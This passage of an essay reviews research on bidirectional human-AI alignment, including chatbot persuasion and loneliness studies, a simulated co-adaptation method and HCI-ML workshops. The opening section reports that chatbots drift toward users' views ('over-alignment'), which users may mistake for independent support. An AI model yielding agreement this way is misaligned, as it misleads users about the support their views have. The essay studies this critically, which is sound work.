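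The researchers conclude that human opinions barely shifted. This is fair as a comparison between groups, but people in every group moved by about three quarters of a point or more, and even the fixed statement was written by a language model. The experiment had no group that read nothing, so it can't separate the effect of AI-written arguments from the ordinary noise in answering the same question twice. The chatbot's shift is also hard to interpret, because the researchers had told it to take a side, and some of its drift toward neutral may have been a return to how the model usually answers. They also write that personalization amplified the shifts in both people and the chatbot, but for people the extra shift was only about 0.06 points, far too small to support the claim in a study of this size.

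Over ten minutes, AI seems to have done most of the adapting. Jiang and colleagues see a danger in this, which they call over-alignment. Participants noticed the gap closing but underestimated by how much. A user who doesn't realize how readily a chatbot gives way may mistake its agreement for independent support. That is a good reason to teach people how chatbots behave and how far to trust them, whether or not anyone's values have changed.

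Longer use might have larger effects. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day study of 981 people, who were to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI collaborated on the study, and two of its authors, Pat Pataranutaporn and Lama Ahmad, later helped organize the Barcelona workshop. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of nine conditions, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or the participant's choice).

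Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did time spent with other people. Because everyone used a chatbot, either change could have come from the season or something else outside the study. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, with daily averages ranging from 1 minute to nearly 28. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people having a bad month may have talked to ChatGPT more.

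The comparisons between conditions are better evidence of cause and effect, because participants were assigned chatbots at random. At the same level of use, people with the engaging voice were 0.11 points less dependent on a five-point scale than people who typed. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than people who chose their own topics, but also slightly less dependent. However, the conditions also affected how long people talked, so adjusting for time spent can distort these comparisons.

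Still, the study offers some evidence that developers can steer how people change, since outcomes varied with voice and topic. It is less clear whether they can steer those changes to people's benefit when loneliness and dependence move in opposite directions, because someone has to decide which matters more. Fang and colleagues also measured feelings and habits, not values, so their results provide little evidence about whether chatbots change people's values.

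### Do both sides gain?

The most direct test of the claim about mutual benefit would compare people and an AI system adapting to each other with the AI system doing all the adapting. *Co-Alignment* (Li and Song, 2025) attempted this with a simulated person. Its method, Bidirectional Cognitive Alignment (BiCA), trains two neural networks together, one standing in for the AI and the other for a person. In the main task, the AI network moves through an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles and sees only the nine squares around it. The person network sees the whole map and sends short messages such as directions and numbers. The pair reached the goal in 85.5% of attempts with BiCA, compared with 70.3% when only the AI network adapted.

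As a safeguard, BiCA gives each side a budget for how far its behavior may drift from where it began. Training penalizes only the drift beyond that budget, by λ × max(0, D − τ), where D is the drift, τ is the budget and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A similar limit on how much an AI system may change its users would be attractive, but much harder to apply to real people. Li and Song could measure the simulated person's drift exactly and correct it directly. A developer can do neither with a real user, and could only penalize the AI for changes it appeared to cause.

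The 15-point gain is weak evidence even within the simulation. The one-way version also lacked BiCA's learned communication code, its instructor and its component for matching the two networks' internal representations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of human adaptation. A bigger problem is that 15 variants of BiCA in the paper's appendix succeeded in only 3% to 16% of attempts, although Li and Song say they tested them in the same environment as the main experiment. They don't explain how small changes could lower the success rate from 85.5%, and until someone does, the main result deserves little weight.

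Li and Song also acknowledge that they did not test human participants or natural language, and that each attempt lasted at most 80 steps. They say that AI systems which shape human behavior raise ethical questions that a technical budget can't settle. A simulated partner has no interests of its own, so making it more predictable to the AI harms nobody, but making people more predictable could harm them.

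### Who has to do the adapting?

Published criticism of "aligning humans to AI" is hard to find, but the framework's wording raises worries about the burden on users and about manipulation. Shen and colleagues' 2024 review recommends that people adjust their confidence in a misaligned AI system to match its abilities and track record. This is sound advice for a pupil using an AI tutor, because the pupil can't retrain it. As a policy, it could leave users working around a fault that the developer ought to fix. If the tutor gets 40% of geometry problems wrong, improving it would be better than teaching a thousand pupils to check its answers.

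Manipulation is a worry because the review's account of how society reacts to AI includes efforts to "re-calibrate societal acceptance, and manage potential backlash". That could describe an honest explanation of what a system can and can't do, or equally a company's campaign to wear down justified opposition. The definition of aligning humans to AI doesn't rule out such a campaign.

Shen and colleagues' stated aim partly answers both worries. They want to give people the agency to recognize and stop risky behavior by an AI system. Their framework includes using AI tools, auditing deployed systems, criticizing their output and deciding which tools to reject. People who can do these things are harder to manipulate and better placed to show a developer what needs fixing. This is a strong reply when adapting means learning how a system works or how much to trust it, but a weaker one when it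 means changing behavior or values, because the framework has no test for which of those changes people should welcome and which they should resist.

Refusing to use a system should count as one possible result. For *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues held a workshop with researchers who used language models as research assistants. Participants kept diaries of occasions when a model's behavior clashed with their values, then designed ways of responding. They mostly experienced these clashes as unexpected answers or as breakdowns in a task or social exchange, and seldom as abstract ethical violations. They did, however, see values such as research integrity and sustainability at risk. Some of their designs gave users maps or sliders for understanding and adjusting a model, and participants also proposed deliberately not engaging with it.

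A workshop like this can't show how common that response is, but the response is a useful reminder that adapting successfully doesn't always mean using AI more, or more smoothly. The response also depends on having a choice. A researcher can often close the chatbot and do the work another way, but a pupil whose school has built its homework around an AI tutor may not be able to.

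## The accepted papers and the link between HCI and machine learning

A researcher who gives up on a chatbot and does the work another way leaves no rating. A developer who trains models on ratings won't learn about that decision, but an HCI researcher who asked the same person to keep a diary probably would. The BiAlign organizers hope to close this kind of gap between the two fields.

In their 2024 review, Shen and colleagues compared how the fields collect feedback for alignment, counting NLP together with ML. They found three differences.

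| | ML and NLP research | HCI research |
|---|---|---|
| What people provide | Mostly ratings, rankings and text, with some implicit feedback | A wider range, including sketches and location data |
| When they provide it | Mostly while developers are training the model | Mostly while people are using the system |
| What researchers do with it | Use it as training data | Study it to understand people |

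Both habits make sense. Ratings are easy to collect, and an algorithm can use them directly. A sketch or a recording of someone at work contains more information, but somebody has to interpret it. Shen and colleagues also found that HCI researchers seldom study rating and ranking, although these methods shape the chatbots that many of them investigate. This seems a missed opportunity, because HCI researchers know how to study questions such as how a tired rater chooses between two long answers.

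The contrast is probably a little too sharp. The review left out robotics and computer vision, where ML researchers often train systems on physical demonstrations and images, so it makes ML look more dependent on text and ratings than it is as a whole. The stage of development also explains some of the difference. People using a finished product edit, undo and leave, so anyone who studies them can see more than a rating form captures.

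### What each field could take from the other

*DuoSketch* (2026), which cites the bidirectional framework, studies pairs who develop design ideas with AI support. Suppose, for example, that two designers are working on a bicycle lamp with an image generator. One draws a small clip for attaching the lamp. The other rubs it out and says that riders will be wearing gloves. They generate some images and keep one with a large lever.

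An ordinary preference dataset would record only that the designers chose the lever over the clip. Suppose they could have had any of eight equally likely reasons. Identifying the right one takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. A choice between two images supplies at most one bit, so the developer needs at least three choices, even if the designers never make a mistake and every pair of images differs in exactly the right way. If they pick the wrong image one time in five, the mistakes add H(0.2) ≈ 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so each choice supplies at most 0.28 bits. The developer then needs about eleven choices, whereas the remark about gloves could identify the reason at once.

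ML researchers could therefore train the generator on the sketches, erasures and remarks as well as the final choice. Shen and colleagues call for models that can learn from free-form descriptions, multimedia and sensor recordings. They also want interfaces that infer what a person values and check that inference while the person works. The check is important, since the designer may have erased the clip only because it was badly drawn. *DuoSketch* also cites a 2026 paper, *When Drawing Is Not Enough*, on adding spontaneous speech to sketches so that a model can better interpret what someone intends.

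HCI researchers could borrow a way of testing their interpretations from machine learning. Suppose they watch twelve pairs and conclude that designers reject the features they erase. With records of a thousand sessions, they could train one model with the erasures and another without them, then compare how well each predicts the designs that pairs keep in new sessions. If the first model does no better, either the pattern doesn't hold beyond those twelve pairs or the model can't use it.

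The review suggests using the Bradley-Terry model to turn feedback into training signals, but this could discard much of the information in the designers' feedback. If a developer reduces the remark about gloves to a higher score for the lever, the generator may learn to favor levers in general and put one on a desk lamp.

Even with the remark intact, the session mostly shows what the designers intend and only indirectly reveals their values. Arzberger and colleagues similarly object that existing interactive tools tend to record preferences, which are easier to express than values but aren't the same thing. They argue that text makes the problem worse because people often act on values they struggle to put into words. A wider range of signals would help, but someone would still have to work out which values lie behind them.

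ML researchers could also borrow the much simpler practice of testing a tool on the people it is meant for. The review cites a study by Shen and Huang of AI explanations that developers and researchers had considered effective, but that people did not find useful when looking for an AI system's errors in realistic use. A benchmark of the explanations alone could easily have missed this.

### What is known about the accepted papers

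ICLR's public pages for the Singapore workshop don't list the accepted papers, which would be the natural place to look for such exchanges. ICLR's *Paper Award Announcement* (2025) names the four organizers who presented it but not the winners. The entries for the two poster sessions, both called *Poster and Coffee break*, don't include paper titles. The organizers later reported more than 100 submissions but didn't say how many were accepted.

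In the Barcelona proposal, which came before the submissions, Shen and colleagues invited position papers, posters and brief research notes from HCI, AI, psychology and the social sciences. They probably expected a small selection, since the 20 minutes set aside for lightning talks would fit ten papers at two minutes each.

This is too little to show which themes dominated, how many papers had authors from both fields, or whether HCI work won any awards in Singapore. *Co-Alignment*, *Co-Constructing Alignment* and *Editable XAI* all concern bidirectional alignment, but none is confirmed as a workshop paper.

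The proposal lists example papers under each of its four themes, which shows what kind of work the organizers hoped to attract. The 14 papers range from a 1996 article on value-sensitive design (designing technology around the values of the people it affects) to Carroll and colleagues' mathematics of changing preferences. *ScatterShot*, a 2023 paper by Sherry Wu, Shen and others, links the two fields. It presents an interactive tool for choosing the examples that show a language model how to transform text. Designing such a tool is HCI work, and the examples a person chooses directly affect what the model does.

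Nine of the 14 papers have at least one Barcelona organizer as a co-author. This suggests the team can work across the two fields, but it's weak evidence that the idea had spread beyond the organizers. *ScatterShot* also predates the first BiAlign meeting by two years, so it can't have resulted from the series.

### Has research practice changed?

Turnout and submissions show interest, but a change in practice would mean, for example, that an ML researcher starts testing methods on people or an HCI researcher uses data on what users did to retrain a model.

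Li and Song approached mutual adaptation from the ML side. Besides the main result discussed earlier, they reported a 46% improvement in what they call synergy and a 23% gain in robustness under conditions unlike those in training. Although no people took part in their tests, they concluded that bidirectional alignment may be essential for AI systems to become genuine partners.

Arzberger and colleagues did the reverse. They recruited the 12 participants in their diary study from engineering, the social sciences and the humanities through personal academic networks. After two weeks of diary entries, they held four workshops of about three hours each, one in person and three online. Participants used pictures as metaphors for what they wanted to do about a clash, then designed a response using a collection of buttons, sliders and other interface parts. The researchers learned a good deal about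 what these 12 people wanted, but they didn't build the designs or change a model.

A developer could still use the diaries. Participants recorded what they had asked for and why, where the answer went wrong, and what they did about it. If someone rewrote the answer, the original and the rewrite would form a preference pair, much like those developers already use in training, with a reason attached. Twelve people could not supply enough pairs to train a large model, but a company could build the same questions into its product and ask users for permission to learn from their answers.

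The fields also treat disagreement differently, which could make joint work harder. Anne Arzberger and Enrico Liscio grouped the workshop material separately, then discussed their interpretations. They did not calculate how often they agreed because they considered differences in how people interpret values worth preserving. For the same reason, they object to alignment methods that combine many raters' judgments into a single signal. An ML reviewer might see the missing agreement figure as a flaw, while an HCI reviewer might think calculating one would be misguided.

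Arzberger and colleagues also describe some recent research on bidirectional alignment as "top-down and conceptual". The description fits the framework, which Shen's team built from published papers without asking users how they wanted to take part in alignment. It fits the workshop series as a whole less well, because one of the Barcelona themes included participatory design, in which a system's future users help design it.

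*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) came closer to combining the two fields. It concerns explainable AI (XAI), specifically explanations that both a person and an AI system can edit. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, and the explanation is that the applicant changed jobs twice in a year. A loan officer could only read an ordinary explanation, but might edit this one to add an exception for seasonal workers. The officer learns from the explanation how the model works, and the model could learn from the officer's edit, so the tool serves both directions of the framework.

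The paper appeared in the main CHI programme in Barcelona, in the same week as the BiAlign workshop. It has "Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment" in its subtitle, and its authors classified it under both machine learning and empirical HCI research. This is good evidence that the series' vocabulary has reached researchers outside the organizing team, but weaker evidence that the meetings changed what those researchers do. Its keywords also include interactive machine learning, an older research area in which people correct a model as it learns. The authors might have done much the same work under that name.

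Citations are also limited evidence of a link between HCI and machine learning. Both *DuoSketch* and *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) cite the NeurIPS position paper, but a researcher can cite a framework without changing any methods. New collaborations between people who met at a workshop would be stronger evidence. In at least one case, the collaboration came first, since Pataranutaporn and Ahmad worked on the ChatGPT loneliness study before helping to organize the Barcelona workshop.

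### Joint publications

A publication that participants wrote together would be better evidence than attendance, because people from different fields have to agree on its content. The NeurIPS position paper hardly qualifies, because its framework predates the meetings.

For the Barcelona workshop, Shen and colleagues promised a report and a collection of the accepted papers, possibly as a special issue of *ACM ToCHI* or *ACM TIIS*.

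A different workshop shows what a joint publication can involve. In September 2025, Chen and colleagues, the group that studies changing human-AI workflows, brought together 70 people from 43 institutions in eight countries to discuss how people and AI could work in flexible teams. They surveyed participants beforehand to choose the topics. The workshop lasted two days, and the second included topic discussions, rotating groups and longer brainstorming sessions. The organizers combined these discussions with written summaries from facilitators and participants, and published the result in July 2026.

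At that pace, a report from Barcelona would appear in February 2027, so it is too early to say the organizers have broken their promise. They planned only 65 minutes of group work in Barcelona, compared with most of a day at the September workshop, so a similarly detailed report would be surprising.

### Was the HCI voice missing?

The organizers' complaint that HCI was missing from three alignment workshops in 2024 is hard to check. Shen and colleagues don't present a proper test, which would examine the organizers, speakers and papers at all three workshops.

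The little evidence available is mixed. An online reading list on human-AI coevolution includes *Chain of Alignment* alongside the position paper by Shen and colleagues. According to the list, *Chain of Alignment* comes from the NeurIPS 2024 workshop on pluralistic alignment and is about combining what the public wants with expert knowledge when aligning language models. Finding out what the public wants is close to HCI's concerns, so at least part of that workshop was about people as well as algorithms. But political scientists or ML researchers can also write papers on public opinion, so this one doesn't show that HCI researchers took part.

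It is even harder to tell from the subject of the ICLR 2024 workshop on representational alignment whether it involved HCI. Comparing how people and machines represent the world can involve a lot of psychology without any research on how people use computers.

ICLR's workshop on Human-AI Coevolution met in Singapore the day before BiAlign. It covered mutual adaptation at several scales, from one person working with one AI agent to long-term effects on health care and criminal justice. Its website also directed visitors to the accepted articles.
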